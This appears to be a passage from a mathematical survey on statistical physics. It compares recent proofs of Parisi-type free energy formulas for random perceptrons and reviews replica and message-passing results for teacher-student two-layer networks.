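The Parisi formula gives the free energy of a large class of spin glasses, but Mourrat warns in *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula* that direct generalisations of it give invalid predictions for many other models. In the autumn of 2026, several independent papers proved the path formula for the perceptron at every temperature and every $\alpha$. The table follows the account of Chen and Mourrat, who compare these theorems with their own.

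| Theorem | Weights | Condition on the reward $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *The free energy of the Ising random perceptron* | ±1 | bounded, measurable |
| OpenAI, *The free energy of the spherical random perceptron* | fixed length | bounded, continuous |
| P. M. Aronow and Patrick Lopatto | fixed length | bounded above, smooth with bounded derivatives |
| Daniel Fu and Youngtak Sohn | both | Lipschitz, may differ at random between examples |
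| Chen and Mourrat | ±1 | of the special form below |

Chen and Mourrat prove the formula for rewards of the form

$$U(x)=\ln\int e^{\sqrt{2t}\,xv-tv^2}\,d\nu(v),$$

where $\nu$ is a distribution with bounded support. If $v$ is $\pm1$ with equal probability, then $U(x)=\ln\cosh(\sqrt{2t}\,x)-t$, which rewards hidden inputs far from zero on either side. The integral introduces one extra random variable $v_\mu$ for each example. The exponent is then linear in the data, with a term $X_{\mu i}w_iv_\mu$ for each entry, so the perceptron becomes a spin glass with two groups of variables. Techniques for such spin glasses supply most of the proof.

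The new step concerns a Hamilton–Jacobi equation whose non-linear term is a product of two gradients. Equations of this kind also arise in the weight-learning model. Chen and Mourrat show that the solution has an explicit formula if the initial condition is a convex function of one group of variables plus any Lipschitz function of the other. In the perceptron, the convex part comes from the weights and does not depend on $U$. The label part can be non-convex, for example when $v=\pm1$ has a mean between $0.58$ and $1$ in absolute value. In the Bayes-optimal case, both parts are convex.

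For general rewards, Chen and Mourrat derive the same formula as a candidate for the limit of the free entropy. They split each hidden input into three Gaussian parts, much as in adaptive interpolation, but give the known part a hierarchical structure that matches the path. They prove that the candidate solves the limiting equation, but not that the free entropy converges to the candidate. The formula agrees with the other theorems in the table wherever those apply.

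### One hidden unit learning from a teacher

Random rewards also let us treat a mismatched student. Suppose the student has one hidden unit with weights of length $\sqrt n$, and the teacher's weight vector has the same length. Split the student's weights into a part along the teacher, with overlap $a$, and a part orthogonal to it. For each example, the teacher's hidden input $h_\mu$ and the label $Y_\mu$ depend only on the component of the data along the teacher. They act as fixed random parameters in a perceptron without a teacher, with reward

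$$U_\mu(v)=-\beta\,\ell\big(Y_\mu,\;a h_\mu+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,v\big).$$

Chen and Mourrat carry out this reduction for inputs from two shifted Gaussian clusters, and note that Fu and Sohn use a similar one for a teacher-student model at zero temperature. For a loss that is Lipschitz in the hidden input and finite on average, the reduction and Fu and Sohn's theorem together give

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}f_n=\sup_{|a|<1}\Big\{\tfrac12\ln(1-a^2)+\inf_p\big[C(p)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\Phi_{U_\mu}(p)\big]\Big\}.$$

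The student-teacher overlap is still one number, but the overlap between samples is the path $a^2+(1-a^2)p(u)$. If the teacher has several units with orthogonal weight vectors, $a$ becomes a vector with one entry per unit and $a^2$ becomes its squared length, so the formula covers one kind of width mismatch between student and teacher.

A student with $K>1$ units needs a path of $K\times K$ matrices, and none of the theorems in the table covers that case.

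### Two-layer students that minimise a loss

Most of the theory for two-layer students consists of replica predictions. In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz and coworkers assume replica symmetry, a known second layer and a student as wide as the teacher. They let $n$ go to infinity before $K$ and treat the case where both grow together only as a heuristic extension. A mismatched student requires four overlap matrices. Here the teacher's overlap with itself is fixed, and symmetry between the units reduces each of the other three to two numbers.

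In the label term, the average of $B\ln B$ from the Bayes-optimal calculation becomes the average of $Z_T\ln Z_S$. Here $Z_T$ is the probability of the label under the teacher, and $Z_S$ is the student's average of $e^{-\beta\ell}$. Sending $\beta$ to infinity gives the error of a student that minimises the loss with weight decay.

They compared the predictions with networks trained by Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise) and by plain gradient descent. The predicted generalisation errors matched both, even though gradient descent does not sample the student's distribution. In part of the range where the student should specialise, Langevin dynamics converges exponentially slowly, so they started near the teacher's weights to reach the specialised state. They also mapped how much weight decay a student needs to approach the Bayes-optimal error.

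In *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, Montanari and Zhou (2026) drop both replica symmetry and the assumption of equal widths. Their teacher's labels depend on $k$ projections of the input, and the student uses a different number of projections. Both numbers stay fixed as $n$ grows. For a two-layer student, they optimise the subspace that the first-layer weights span and then the few remaining parameters. They describe two regimes when teacher and student each use one projection. With enough examples, the loss has a single global minimiser, which correlates with the teacher and which efficient algorithms can find. With fewer examples, there may be many well-separated near-minimisers, or a good minimiser that no efficient algorithm reaches.

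They treat the smallest possible training loss and the loss that an algorithm reaches as separate problems. For the smallest possible loss, they use the replica method to conjecture a Parisi-type formula. They prove what training loss and test error a two-stage version of approximate message passing achieves. They also prove a Parisi-type formula for the algorithm's value when the teacher and student have one projection each. They expect that no polynomial-time algorithm does better, but have not proved it.

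In one numerical test the teacher was a single ReLU and the student used $\sigma(x)=x+\sqrt2(x^2-1)$. Projected gradient descent came close to the predicted errors of the two-stage algorithm. Both had a clearly higher test error than message passing that used the teacher's activation.
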